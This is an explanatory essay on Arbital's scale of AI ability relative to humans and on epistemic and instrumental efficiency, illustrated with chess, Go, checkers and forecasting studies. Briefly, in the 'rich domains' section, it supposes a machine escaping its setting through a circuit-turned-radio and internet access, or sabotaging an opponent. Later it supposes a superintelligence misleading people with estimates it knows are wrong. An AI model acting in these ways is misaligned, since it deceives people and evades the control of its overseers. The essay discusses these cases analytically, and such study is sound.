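# Arbital's scale of AI ability relative to humans, from infrahuman to optimal

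## The levels of the scale and why their order can change

Arbital's scale of ability is a set of named levels for comparing an artificial intelligence with humans at one kind of task. The levels range from "strictly infrahuman", for a machine that can do nothing its operators cannot do, to "optimal", for a machine that no possible player could outperform. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed the scale in the mid-2010s in a long series of wiki pages on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. The levels come from Arbital's *Infrahuman, par-human, superhuman, efficient, optimal*, an undated page whose latest example is from 2017.

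Arbital was the website that held those pages. Yudkowsky pitched the idea in 2014 to the programmer Alexei Andreev, who at first declined but agreed in January 2015 and wrote the code. According to Andreev's *Arbital postmortem* (2018), the site was meant to be a successor to Wikipedia, but although many people wanted to read good explanations, almost nobody would write them. The team switched from AI safety to mathematics, then from explanations to online debate, and the project ended in 2017. The software went to MIRI. On 20 February 2025, RobertM, a developer of the discussion forum LessWrong, and three colleagues announced in *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* that they had moved the public pages there. They estimated Yudkowsky's share of the writing at about a quarter of a million words. Some of it never got past the draft stage, and the pages that bear on the scale are not always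 consistent with one another.

The scale is relative because some questions about a machine's safety depend on who operates it. For example, an absolute measure of skill can't determine whether a tactic will surprise the operators, because that depends on what they would have come up with on their own. A home chess computer that has no chance against a grandmaster can still beat a child every time. A level therefore means little without specifying both the people in the comparison and the domain, which is a class of problems with its own options and rules.

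### From strictly infrahuman to optimal

Most of Yudkowsky's examples come from computer chess, which moved through most of the scale in fifty years. His example of a strictly infrahuman machine is a 1966 chess program playing a human master, who could have come up with any of its moves himself. That seems right, since MIT's Mac Hack, which entered human tournaments in 1967, played like a weak amateur.

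An infrahuman machine, as opposed to a strictly infrahuman one, is still clearly the weaker side but can make some surprising moves. Yudkowsky dates this level to 1986, again relative to a master. That date fits the chess computers then sold in shops better than the best machines of the time, because Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Labs, had earned the American title of master in 1983. At the next level, par-human, a machine sometimes wins and sometimes loses, and is better at some things and worse at others. The example is a home computer in 1991 against a strong amateur. It is hard to dispute because the result depends so much on which amateur is playing.

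High-human means as good as exceptionally competent humans, and Yudkowsky's example is chess "just before 1996". In February 1996, IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match 4–2. It won the rematch in May 1997 by one point. A machine that close to the champion is clearly high-human, and the label arguably still fit in 1997.

For superhuman, Yudkowsky's gloss is that the AI always wins, and his date is 2006. Late that year the program Deep Fritz, running on ordinary PC hardware, beat the world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2, with two wins and four draws. "Always" is therefore too strong, and "reliably beats humans" is a better definition for a game with so many draws. The margin has since become enormous. The best engines have Elo ratings of about 3,700, against 2,837 for the best human in a recent comparison. Under the Elo formula, a player rated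 *d* points below an opponent expects to score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) per game. With *d* = 863 that is about 0.007, or less than one point in a hundred games. (Engines and humans seldom play each other, so the two sets of ratings compare only roughly.)

The next level, efficient, has no everyday equivalent. An efficient machine makes no real error that the humans in the comparison can systematically predict, whether in its estimates (epistemic efficiency) or in its choice of strategy (instrumental efficiency). The scale page uses a simpler test, which is whether human advice still improves the machine's play. For some years, chess provided such a test through "centaur" tournaments, in which a human and an engine played as a team. As long as these teams beat engines playing alone, the human was adding something. Yudkowsky thought the advantage had disappeared by about 2016, but he flagged this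 as a guess, asked readers for a citation, and relied mainly on his impression that nobody had heard much about centaur chess lately. Other chronologies put the change at about 2017, so the date is probably close. The lack of recent news is still weak evidence, because centaur chess could also have faded if its audience lost interest.

"Strongly superhuman" has two senses. In the first, the ceiling of the domain lies far above human performance, and the machine performs orders of magnitude better than people do. Arithmetic isn't mysterious, for example, but a computer can be billions of times better at it in a contest of speed. In the second, the domain is deep enough that people have missed some of its main principles, and the machine's wins shock them. The example is the board game Go in 2017, when masters were coming to terms with Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo. Yudkowsky quotes a remark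 that players had thought they were one or two stones below God and now thought it was more like three or four, where a stone is an extra move that the weaker player gets at the start. The date could also be 2016, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of his generation, 4–1 in March of that year, and expert commentators at first took one of its best moves for a mistake.

Optimal play is perfect play, and Yudkowsky's example is checkers as of 2007, where "God could do no better". The year is correct, since the University of Alberta team behind the checkers program Chinook dated its result to 29 April 2007. The team had solved checkers, but "solving" a game can mean several things. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) distinguishes three. Solving a game ultra-weakly means proving the result of perfect play, without necessarily finding how to achieve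 it. Solving it weakly means also having a strategy that secures that result from the starting position. Solving it strongly means knowing the result from every position that can arise.

Checkers has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the Alberta team weakly solved it, proving that perfect play leads to a draw. They worked backward from the end of the game until they knew the value of every position with ten or fewer pieces, about 39 trillion in all. Then they searched forward from the start until the lines of play reached positions in that database. Capturing is compulsory, so pieces leave the board quickly and the two searches meet sooner. The team had to search only 19 of the roughly 300 three-move openings, because the rest were duplicates or could not affect the result.

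A program that follows this proof will never lose, but that is a little less than Yudkowsky claims for it. The proof shows how to hold the draw, but Schaeffer and his colleagues note that it may not show how to win after the opponent makes a losing mistake. God could do no better than the program against a perfect opponent, but might do better against a human who makes mistakes.

### Why the levels are not a ladder

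In checkers, the top levels arrived in order. By 1996 Chinook was much stronger than any human, and perfect play came eleven years later. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, anyone can play without error after a little practice, so a perfect program draws every game against a practiced human. The program is therefore both optimal and roughly par-human. It is also efficient, since a human adviser could not improve its play, but it can never be superhuman because no play is better than a practiced human's.

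Whether a domain has the higher levels therefore depends on how far the best possible performance exceeds what people can do, which depends on how it is scored. If tic-tac-toe players compete on speed, measured in microseconds, a computer is strongly superhuman at the game, as it is at arithmetic.

A machine can also be strongly superhuman without being efficient. It may play far better than any human, in ways that shock the masters, and still have odd weak spots where a master can see that its move is wrong. Yudkowsky raised this as a possibility, and people later found strange tricks in Go that reliably fool the strongest programs but would not fool a human player. Being superhuman depends on overall results, so a machine can make some blunders and still qualify. Efficiency is stricter in one respect, because a machine is not efficient if people can predict even one kind of blunder it will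 make.

That example depends on Go being a rich domain, one too large and irregular for humans to search for all the best strategies, and whose known rules don't let them exclude surprising ones. Yudkowsky has to imagine a domain that is certainly not rich. In *Logical game*, he describes a universe that contains only a board and two players, and whose laws of physics are the rules of the game. Tic-tac-toe in that universe has no hidden options, and the same is nearly true of tic-tac-toe on paper.

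A player at a real table has many ways to win at chess that no chess manual covers, and Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* lists some of them. A player could annoy the opponent, bribe him with candy or a promise to lose future games, drug him, shoot him, or switch the pieces while he looks away. A machine could force a badly designed circuit to behave as a radio, use it to get onto the internet, and build a smarter machine to help. Yudkowsky takes such a list seriously because all physical things affect one another, even a thrown pebble and the Moon, which makes it hard to show that any list of options is complete. He does not think every such connection is usable, and the pebble's pull on the Moon probably isn't.

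A player's level can therefore depend on what counts as part of the game. In *Superintelligent*, Yudkowsky applies this to a superintelligence, his term for an agent that is strongly superhuman, or else at least optimal, in every cognitive domain. It cannot beat a competent human at tic-tac-toe through its moves alone, but in a real game it might sabotage the other player if it strongly wanted to win.

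The wiki is not quite consistent about board games. In *Logical game*, Yudkowsky says chess is not rich if nothing exists outside the board, but on the scale page he treats Go as rich enough for its masters to miss important principles. Both statements make sense if one takes the two halves of the definition separately. Go is too big to search, which is why AlphaGo could surprise people who had studied the game all their lives. But its rules limit what can happen, so legal moves can't affect anything outside the game, such as the referee.

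### Other lists of levels

*Superintelligent*, which Yudkowsky and other editors last updated in June 2016, gives a different list: subhuman (or infrahuman), par-human, weakly superhuman, strongly superhuman and optimal. Weakly superhuman means better than all humans most of the time and better than most humans all of the time, which would describe Deep Blue in 1997 rather well. The list leaves out the high-human, "strictly infrahuman" and efficient levels, and it compares the AI with humans in general instead of with its operators. Yudkowsky discusses efficiency later on the page as something one should expect of any superintelligence, because it follows from being superhuman everywhere, rather than as a step towards superintelligence.

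Yudkowsky's scale page also mentions Wikipedia's list of five classes: optimal, super-human, high-human, par-human and sub-human. The names are nearly the same as his, but Wikipedia defines high-human as better than most humans and par-human as similar to most humans. Most humans play chess badly or not at all, so the home computer of 1991 would be high-human on Wikipedia's list but only par-human on Yudkowsky's scale, where it is compared with a strong amateur.

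*Levels of AGI* (artificial general intelligence), a 2023 Google DeepMind paper by Morris and colleagues, grades AI systems by how general they are and how well they perform, using explicit human percentiles for several of the performance levels. According to a summary in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), an "emerging" system is about equal to an unskilled human. "Competent", "expert" and "virtuoso" systems perform at the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everybody. AlphaGo is classed as a virtuoso narrow system.

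Percentiles have the advantage of being measurable, given enough willing humans, but they can't distinguish between systems that are better than the best human. A program slightly better than the world champion gets the same percentile as one a billion times faster than him, or as a perfect player. A high percentile also doesn't show that a system is efficient, because a system can outperform 99% of people while making mistakes that any of them would catch.

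DeepMind's researchers have since moved away from a single grade. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) divide cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition. They propose giving the same unpublished tasks to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, then placing the system on the human distribution for each faculty. This produces a profile of the system's strengths and weaknesses. They add that even a system at the 99th percentile on all ten would need further scrutiny, because no practical sample captures everything that humans can do.

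A second DeepMind group has come closer to Yudkowsky's idea of efficiency, apparently unintentionally. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) consider a "human obsolescence" definition of superintelligence, which a system meets when it does virtually as well alone as it does working with a large group of humans. This extends the centaur chess test from one game to general intelligence. They decide against the definition, partly because it may be much stricter than they need and partly because people would still have to direct such a system toward results they find worthwhile.

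Their working definition is more concrete: a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, so a threshold relative to humans keeps moving. Yudkowsky's scale does not fix a year, so its thresholds move too. For example, a grandmaster can criticize a chess program much better with a chess engine than without one, and the scale page does not specify whether an efficient program has to satisfy the grandmaster with or without the engine.

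### The trouble with "human-level"

Yudkowsky uses "par-human" for the middle of the scale to replace more familiar terms. He objects that "human-equivalent" suggests an AI with a human balance of abilities, one about as good as a person at both conversation and arithmetic. He thinks such an AI is unlikely, and nobody has built one.

Another problem with "human-level AI" is that writers often use it to mean general intelligence. Narrow programs have reached and passed human ability in many domains without being general, and a machine might be general but still weaker than a human overall. People find such a machine hard to picture because the apparent gap between chimpanzees and humans is so wide, and no living species shows human-style generality at a lower level, but AI need not develop along the same path. Arbital also advises dropping the phrase because somebody so often derails the conversation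 by objecting that AIs won't have a humanlike mix of skills.

The research group AI Impacts made a similar argument in *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI*. If an AI's skills improve at different rates, many of them will be far past the human level by the time the slowest reaches it. Most people would therefore call the first machine to match people at everything extremely superhuman. Genewein and colleagues now expect the same of the first AGI, since current models are already superhuman in many respects.

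The models of the last two years show this. In 2025 *A Definition of AGI* scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% of the abilities of a well-educated adult. That number is out of date, and it was never very informative on its own, because it averaged strong results on knowledge with critical deficits in storing long-term memories, an uneven profile unlike an educated adult's.

A far more extreme case has since occurred in mathematics. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that tightly limits how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a standard estimate. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that independent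 mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several different checkers.

No human mathematician managed to prove the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, but helping to prove it does not put Claude at the top of the scale. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Human advice was still improving the result, so this one case suggests that the model was not yet efficient at this work.

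"Strongly superhuman" in the sense of Go in 2017 is a closer match, because nobody can yet explain the proof. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). It isn't clear whether mathematicians are missing some deep principle, as the Go masters were, or only a clear explanation.

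Earlier in the same year, *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) listed things that current models still did badly: applying common sense, updating what they know, understanding other minds, and noticing and correcting their own errors partway through a task. Models may already have improved at some of these. The paper's main warning is about judging a model's ability at one task by its performance on another. People would assume that a human who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also spot an obvious slip in their own work, and they would usually be right. The same assumption about a model can be badly wrong, and calling the model "human-equivalent" encourages people to make it.

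## Epistemic efficiency: estimates whose errors humans cannot predict

An agent is epistemically efficient, relative to some group of people, if those people cannot predict the direction of its errors. Its estimates may still be badly wrong. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* uses the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence may not know the exact number, but humans should not expect to know in advance that its figure will be 10% too high, because it could follow the same reasoning and lower the figure itself. In Yudkowsky's second version, about the Sun, a human expects an underestimate "because hydrogen atoms are pretty light", but the superintelligence also knows that they are light.

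Efficiency therefore demands much less than omniscience. Write *T* for the true value, *A* for the agent's estimate and *H* for everything the human knows, including *A*. The agent is epistemically efficient relative to that human if

E[*T* − *A* | *H*] = 0

so that the human, after weighing everything they know, expects an average error of zero. The condition on *H* matters a great deal. A forecaster's errors can average out to zero over a year and still be predictable, if she is too high every summer and too low every winter, because anyone with a calendar can correct her.

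If the condition holds, the human's best estimate is *A*, and human judgment adds nothing to it. This is the centaur chess test applied to beliefs, and it requires more deference than ordinary accuracy would justify. Someone whose best guess is 140, and who then learns that an efficient agent's estimate is 100, should move all the way to 100 rather than to a compromise.

### Why greater accuracy is not enough

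Suppose that an agent's errors have a standard deviation of 20 and a human's have one of 25. Both are unbiased, the errors are independent, and nobody has any other information about the quantity. The agent's estimate is 100 and the human's is 140. The best combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance:

(100/20² + 140/25²) / (1/20² + 1/25²) ≈ 115.6

The human estimates less accurately than the agent but can still predict that the agent's estimate is too low. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the truth has about an 84% chance of being above 100. Combining the two estimates also reduces the standard deviation of the error from 20 to about 15.6.

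Now suppose the agent had known the human's estimate and how far to trust it. Its own estimate would have been 115.6, and the human could not have improved it. The human also can't improve the agent's estimate if they have only the agent's information and their error is the agent's error plus an independent error with a standard deviation of 15. The human's standard deviation is still 25, since 20² + 15² = 25², but the best combined estimate is now the agent's own, 100. Both accuracies are the same as before, so accuracy alone can't determine whether an agent is efficient.

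A second forecaster's estimate helps correct the agent's to the extent that the disagreement between them predicts the agent's error. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026) work this out for probability forecasts in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*. Let *d* be the second forecaster's estimate minus the first's, and let *e* be the first's estimate minus the truth. The best correction moves the first estimate a fraction −E[*de*]/E[*d*²] of the way toward the second, and it reduces the mean squared error by E[*de*]²/E[*d*²]. In the example with independent errors, E[*de*] is −400 and E[*d*²] is 1,025, so the fraction is 0.39, which moves the estimate from 100 to 115.6. If E[*de*] is zero, this correction does not reduce the mean squared error, however accurate the second forecaster is alone.

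They tested this on 4,974 questions with known answers, using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between a probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. Their best language model scored about 25% worse than the existing forecasts, which came from prediction markets, crowds and statistical models. Adding the language models' forecasts still improved the existing ones by 3.35%. The language models were less accurate here, and were fairly modest ones with open weights, but the same mathematics applies when humans are less accurate. Showing a model the existing forecast before it answered roughly halved how much it could improve that forecast, presumably because its answer was no longer independent.

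### The analogy with markets

A large financial market is the closest thing in ordinary life to an efficient agent. The efficient markets hypothesis holds that prices already reflect the available information, so traders can't reliably profit from it. Arbital applies this to short-term prices of heavily traded shares. Anyone who thinks they can reliably predict 10% changes in the share prices of S&P 500 companies over a month is mistaken. Those prices can be wrong, and they sometimes correct sharply, but people can't reliably predict the corrections. One reader commented that they had felt this in a market game, where the market might well be wrong and they might win a bet, but on average they would lose money.

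The analogy also explains why a good record may not refute efficiency. Someone who makes steady money from a simple strategy of selling options may only be collecting small gains until a rare event wipes them out. A person who has corrected an AI successfully ten times may be in the same position.

The analogy has other weaknesses. A trader who spots a mispriced share can profit by trading it, and the trades push the price toward its proper value. The market therefore corrects itself even if no participant understands much. A lone AI has no rival traders to correct its mistakes and must find them itself. Markets are evidence that something can be nearly efficient without being omniscient, but not that a sufficiently clever agent will be nearly efficient.

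Share prices don't quite satisfy the formula over long periods, either. Investors expect a reward for bearing risk, so it is easy to predict that a broad share index will be higher in twenty years. Mispricing can also last where few people trade or where betting against a price is expensive. Some people also have private information that helps them predict prices, so Yudkowsky excludes it when he compares outguessing a superintelligence to predicting a 20% rise in Microsoft's shares six months ahead.

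A market's efficiency also depends on who is trying to beat it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, reports meeting a founder whose AI had supposedly turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. Alexander believes the claim, though founders with bad results have less reason to mention them. If it is true, prices that were efficient relative to nearly every human were not efficient relative to that AI.

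### Whether a superintelligence must be efficient

An efficient agent must be able to learn a model of the world that predicts at least as well as any human's or human institution's. If the truth is sometimes a hypothesis that people can consider and the agent can't, people will sometimes be able to predict the agent's errors. For example, a program that can only fit straight lines to ice cream sales will overestimate them every winter. A child who knows about seasons can predict this error, and more data or computing power won't remove it.

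A comment on Arbital's page offers a short proof that a superintelligence must be efficient at every task. It has two premises:

1. An AI will not knowingly be biased, because it would correct any bias it knew of.
2. A superintelligence is by definition better than humans at predicting the errors that remain in its own predictions.

Suppose humans can predict some error that the superintelligence makes. By the second premise, it can predict the error too. It then knows that it is biased, which contradicts the first premise. The comment concludes, "so a superintelligence cannot be efficient at any task", but the argument was supposed to show the opposite, so "efficient" should read "inefficient". The premises also have problems.

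The first premise is reasonable if the agent knows the direction and rough size of its bias, but an agent that only suspects some kind of bias doesn't know what to correct. The premise concerns what the agent believes, not what it tells people. A superintelligence with efficient beliefs might still give people a figure it knew to be too low if misleading them served its goals.

Today's forecasting bots don't reliably correct their own biases. *AI Forecasting in 2026*, a research review by the forecasting platform Metaculus, reports that Platt scaling, which adjusts probabilities with a curve fitted to past forecasts and outcomes, improved the bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. This improvement means the bots had a systematic bias that a simple formula could reduce.

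The second premise is weaker, because being better on average doesn't mean catching every error. In the example with independent normal errors, the human is closer to the truth about 43% of the time despite being less accurate overall. An agent could be strongly superhuman at predicting its own errors and still have odd weak spots, as Go programs do at Go. The proof needs the stronger premise that the agent can predict every error that any human can predict, which is nearly the same as the conclusion.

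Private information causes a separate problem. Someone who has looked at a coin under a cup knows that a 50% estimate of heads is wrong and in which direction, but the agent can't work out what the person saw, however intelligent it is. *H* should exclude facts that the agent has no way of learning, because otherwise only an omniscient agent could be efficient relative to someone with private information.

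Arbital's original argument is that a superintelligence can use any thought process that people can use. This is more persuasive than the proof because it doesn't depend on averages. But an agent that could follow a line of reasoning might not do so on a given question, or might not recognize that the reasoning was good. Yudkowsky claims only that superintelligence should "almost always" imply efficient estimates, which seems about right.

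### A formal relative: logical induction

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI, defines good reasoning mathematically in a way that resembles epistemic efficiency. Its reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a separate process proves more and more theorems. Each probability can be treated as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling these shares that a computer can work out in polynomial time, meaning the time needed on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

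For example, suppose the reasoner has to predict a sequence of digits of π too remote for anyone to calculate in time. If no trader of this kind can find a pattern in them, the reasoner's probability for each possible digit must approach 10%. If it stayed at 15% for the digit 7, a trader could sell shares in 7 forever and make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and his colleagues also proved that logical inductors exist. Their algorithm simulates a growing list of traders and sets each day's prices so that the traders' combined bets can gain almost nothing.

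Both definitions require beliefs to withstand a particular class of critics rather than an omniscient one. But the guarantee for logical induction concerns the long run. A trader may profit for a billion days as long as its total profit stays finite, so the theorem doesn't show that the reasoner's estimate today is efficient. The algorithm is also far too slow to be useful in practice, and polynomial-time traders are only a rough stand-in for human critics.

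### Do people still improve AI forecasts?

Most studies of AI forecasting compare the accuracy of humans and machines, which is now very close. Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots answer the same questions before anyone knows the outcomes. In the second quarter of 2025 the bots scored −20.03 against the humans, where zero is a tie. In spring 2026 they scored −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) puts the latest gap at −0.26, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

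A tie suggests that the bots are not efficient relative to the professionals. If two forecasts differ, the Brier score of their average is better than the average of their two scores. With forecasts of 60% and 80%, for example, the gain is 0.01 whether or not the event happens. A similar rule holds for Metaculus's scores, which use the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Since the bots were slightly behind, an even mixture of the two teams' probabilities would have beaten the bots on those questions, by an amount that depends on how much the teams disagreed.

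*AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI system of that name, directly tests combining the AI's forecasts with human judgment, using market prices as a proxy for human judgment. Bots also trade on these markets, so the prices don't reflect human judgment alone. On 1,610 questions from heavily traded markets, the AI's Brier score was 0.126 and the market's was 0.111. The best weighted average of the two scored 0.106 and gave the market two-thirds of the weight, so the prices clearly improved the AI's forecasts.

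On an easier set of market questions, the AI scored 0.075, the market 0.097 and the combination 0.079, so combining the AI's forecast with the market price did not improve it. But the AI had apparently already seen the prices, since the report elsewhere gives its score as 0.075 with them and 0.085 without. The same thing happens in the worked example, where the correction disappears once the agent has used the human's information. These tests used past events, so answers could have leaked to the AI, but the system's developers checked for this and found little effect.

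Many systems use such information badly. That second set came from ForecastBench, a benchmark whose questions often include a recent market price. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected that the human forecasts dated from 2024. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells human forecasting, but the institute acknowledges the same limitation.

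*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with the market price instead. Of 527 forecasters, nearly all of them AI systems, 442 did significantly worse than the price. None was demonstrably better after a correction for the number of tests, although the leading AI system, from Cassi AI, and the superforecasters came close. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect forecasts score 100, the benchmark's own baseline models scored 51.5 when they weren't given the price and 68.1 when they were, but they would have scored about 70.9 by copying it. A person who knew only a question's market price could have improved these models' forecasts by moving them toward it.

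Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026) provide the best evidence on the other side in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*. They asked language models, 346 managers and three investors to predict which of 30 Kickstarter projects would raise the most money, while fundraising was still under way. The best model's ranking correlated at 0.74 with the actual ranking, compared with 0.45 for the best human result. Combining human and AI forecasts did not beat the best model alone. However, 30 projects is a small sample, and nobody knew which model was best until the results came in, so it is a hard standard for any combination to beat.

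Even when people have something to add to an AI's estimate, they may not add it well. *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) reports a pilot study on 30 live questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On Brier scores multiplied by 100, where lower is better, the AI models alone averaged 5.5 and unaided people averaged 14.7. Of the people who worked with an AI, 24 mostly adopted its answers and scored 10.4, while nine used it to check a guess they had already made and scored 31.7. Another nine reasoned back and forth with it and scored 3.8, better than any of the models alone. Ming sorted people into these groups afterward, and the best-scoring group had only nine people. If the result holds up, the same AI could be efficient relative to most of its users but not relative to the few who can reason with it this way.

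## Instrumental efficiency: strategies that humans cannot improve

An agent can estimate everything well and still act badly, because it may never think of the best thing to do. Instrumental efficiency concerns this choice of strategy. An agent is instrumentally efficient, relative to some group of people, if its strategy gets it at least as much of what it wants as the best strategy those people can think of. Let *U* be the agent's utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that stands for what it wants. Let π_A be the policy it follows and Π_H the set of policies the people can think of. The condition is

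E[*U* | π_A] ≥ E[*U* | π] for every π in Π_H

People should work out both sides knowing which policy the agent chose. If they preferred a different plan beforehand and the agent is efficient, its choice is evidence that their plan has a flaw.

Arbital qualifies the definition in three ways. Efficiency is relative to particular people, so a chess program may be efficient relative to a casual player but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to think. It applies within a domain, so pointing out that the program could have won by bribing the referee doesn't identify a mistake in its chess. It is also judged by the agent's own preferences. The usual example is a paperclip maximizer, a hypothetical agent whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If it melts down hospital beds for their steel, most people can think of a plan they would prefer, but the agent has made a mistake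 only if that plan also yields more paperclips.

Humans cannot improve on an instrumentally efficient agent's strategies, so the agent must be able to conceive of any useful strategy that people can. Markets are the best everyday example of efficient estimates, but they don't illustrate instrumental efficiency, because a price isn't a choice between plans. For example, nobody knows how to spend a hundred million dollars on a market to produce a thorium reactor design that no engineer could improve.

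### What follows from seeing a better plan

If someone claims that a superintelligence would follow policy π0, but we can see a policy π1 that seems to give it more expected utility, Yudkowsky treats the claim as refuted by default. The agent won't necessarily choose π1, because there may be an even better policy that nobody has thought of.

For example, someone predicts that a paperclip maximizer will carry out plan X, which should yield 100 paperclips, and you notice that plan Y should yield 120. If the agent does X, you can conclude that Y has a hidden flaw, X is better than it looks, or both. If it does neither, it may have found a plan Z that yields 150.

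Arbital recommends skipping the exceptions in ordinary argument and replying that the agent wouldn't do X because Y makes more paperclips. This seems fair when X came up only because somebody suggested it. A defender of X would have to suppose some unknown fact that favors it, and we usually have no more reason to expect such a fact than one that favors Y.

The rule counts more strongly against X when the estimates are more accurate. Suppose the true yields of X and Y are independent and normally distributed around 100 and 120. If each has a standard deviation of 30, the probability that Y is better is only about 68%. If each has a standard deviation of 5, it is 99.8%. X also has to beat every other plan the agent can find, so its chances are lower than the comparison with Y suggests. Still, a person comparing two rough guesses about an unfamiliar technology has a much weaker case against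 X than the notation implies.

### The time machine

Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents* compares a paperclip maximizer to a time machine connected to an output channel. For every possible output, the machine looks ahead and counts the paperclips that would result, then produces the output that leads to the most. It has no intentions and contains no mind to persuade. People tend to imagine a paperclip maximizer as a mind they could reason with. They might explain that humans are very productive, so it could get more paperclips by trading with them than by turning them into paperclips.

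The machine would output an offer to trade if that led to the most paperclips. People's reasons for wanting to trade would affect its choice only if they affected the number of paperclips.

The time machine metaphor overstates what an efficient agent can do. A time machine could find a 4096-bit encryption key by looking ahead to see which string of bits works, but a real superintelligence could not do that. The time machine would also buy the winning lottery ticket every time, whereas an efficient agent that didn't know the numbers would usually keep its money. And while the time machine has nothing to learn from anybody, a real agent may lack information that people have, so telling it a new fact could change its plans even if it had already considered every argument they could make.

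### Deep Blue and RandomBlue

Anyone who could always predict Deep Blue's next move could play chess just as well by making the predicted moves. In general, according to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, less intelligent agents can't predict exactly what more intelligent ones will do where perfect play is out of reach. They can still predict the result. As a chess program improves, a weaker player becomes less sure of its next move and more sure that the program will win.

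Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* illustrates this with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, you assign a probability to every legal option. RandomBlue picks its move at random using your probabilities. Say you give 60% to a rook move and 1% to a pawn move that looks pointless. You expect the pawn move equally often from both players, but you should react to it in opposite ways. If RandomBlue moves the pawn, it has randomly picked a bad move, and you should expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue moves the pawn, you should expect to do worse than you did before the move. Deep Blue plays a move only if it rates it above every other move, including the rook move, so it has probably found something you missed.

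A list of probabilities for the next move therefore leaves out much of what you believe about a player. If you gave each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%, your probabilities would be perfectly calibrated over many games, even though a player who chose moves at random with those probabilities would be hopeless.

Go professionals now reason this way about machines. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报 [Yangcheng Evening News], 2026) observes that when an AI starts a fight or leaves one of its unsettled groups alone, its human opponent can be almost certain that the AI has a follow-up ready.

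The inference fails if the machine has made a mistake. In the first game of the 1997 match, a bug reportedly made Deep Blue play a random move, and Kasparov's camp took it for a sign of very deep calculation.

### Do people still improve chess engines?

Arbital's pages disagree about chess programs. Arbital puts them at about the efficient level in 2016 on the scale page, because human advice seemed to have stopped helping. But on the page that defines efficiency, Arbital says instrumentally efficient agents are unknown outside very limited domains such as tic-tac-toe. Chess programs don't qualify because some of their apparent mistakes are real, and a human who proposes a better move might be right.

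Part of the disagreement is about which humans to compare the program with. The definition page accepts that a modern chess program is efficient relative to an ordinary person, who will never find a real mistake by studying the board. But the scale page relies on centaur chess, whose players were skilled at working with engines, so distinguishing between groups of humans doesn't remove the conflict.

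The pages also use two different tests, whether advice adds anything and whether people can predict an error. In principle these are equivalent. An adviser who can predict some kind of error, and knows a better move, can improve the program's play by speaking up only when that error arises. If she can't predict any errors, her advice won't improve the play on average.

If human advice does not improve a chess engine's tournament results, that is only weak evidence that the engine makes no predictable errors. A grandmaster may improve on the engine's moves in blocked positions but lose the gain by wrongly overruling it in open ones. The engine may also have a weakness that never comes up against normal opponents. And chess has so many draws that a better move often doesn't change the result.

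The best recent data come from correspondence chess, in which players have days for each move and may use engines. The latest world championship final began in December 2024. Tani (2026), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, reports that by August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games and drawn all of them. The remaining games may be more likely to produce a win, since dull positions are easier to finish early. Still, wins are now rare at this level, and the only ones in one earlier event reportedly resulted from a player's death.

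These draws don't show how much the humans contribute. Everybody has an engine and no engine enters alone, so the results would look the same if the humans added nothing, if all the finalists added about the same amount, or if the humans found improvements too small to turn a draw into a win. A better test would match an engine against the same engine with a human adviser, on equal hardware, over many games.

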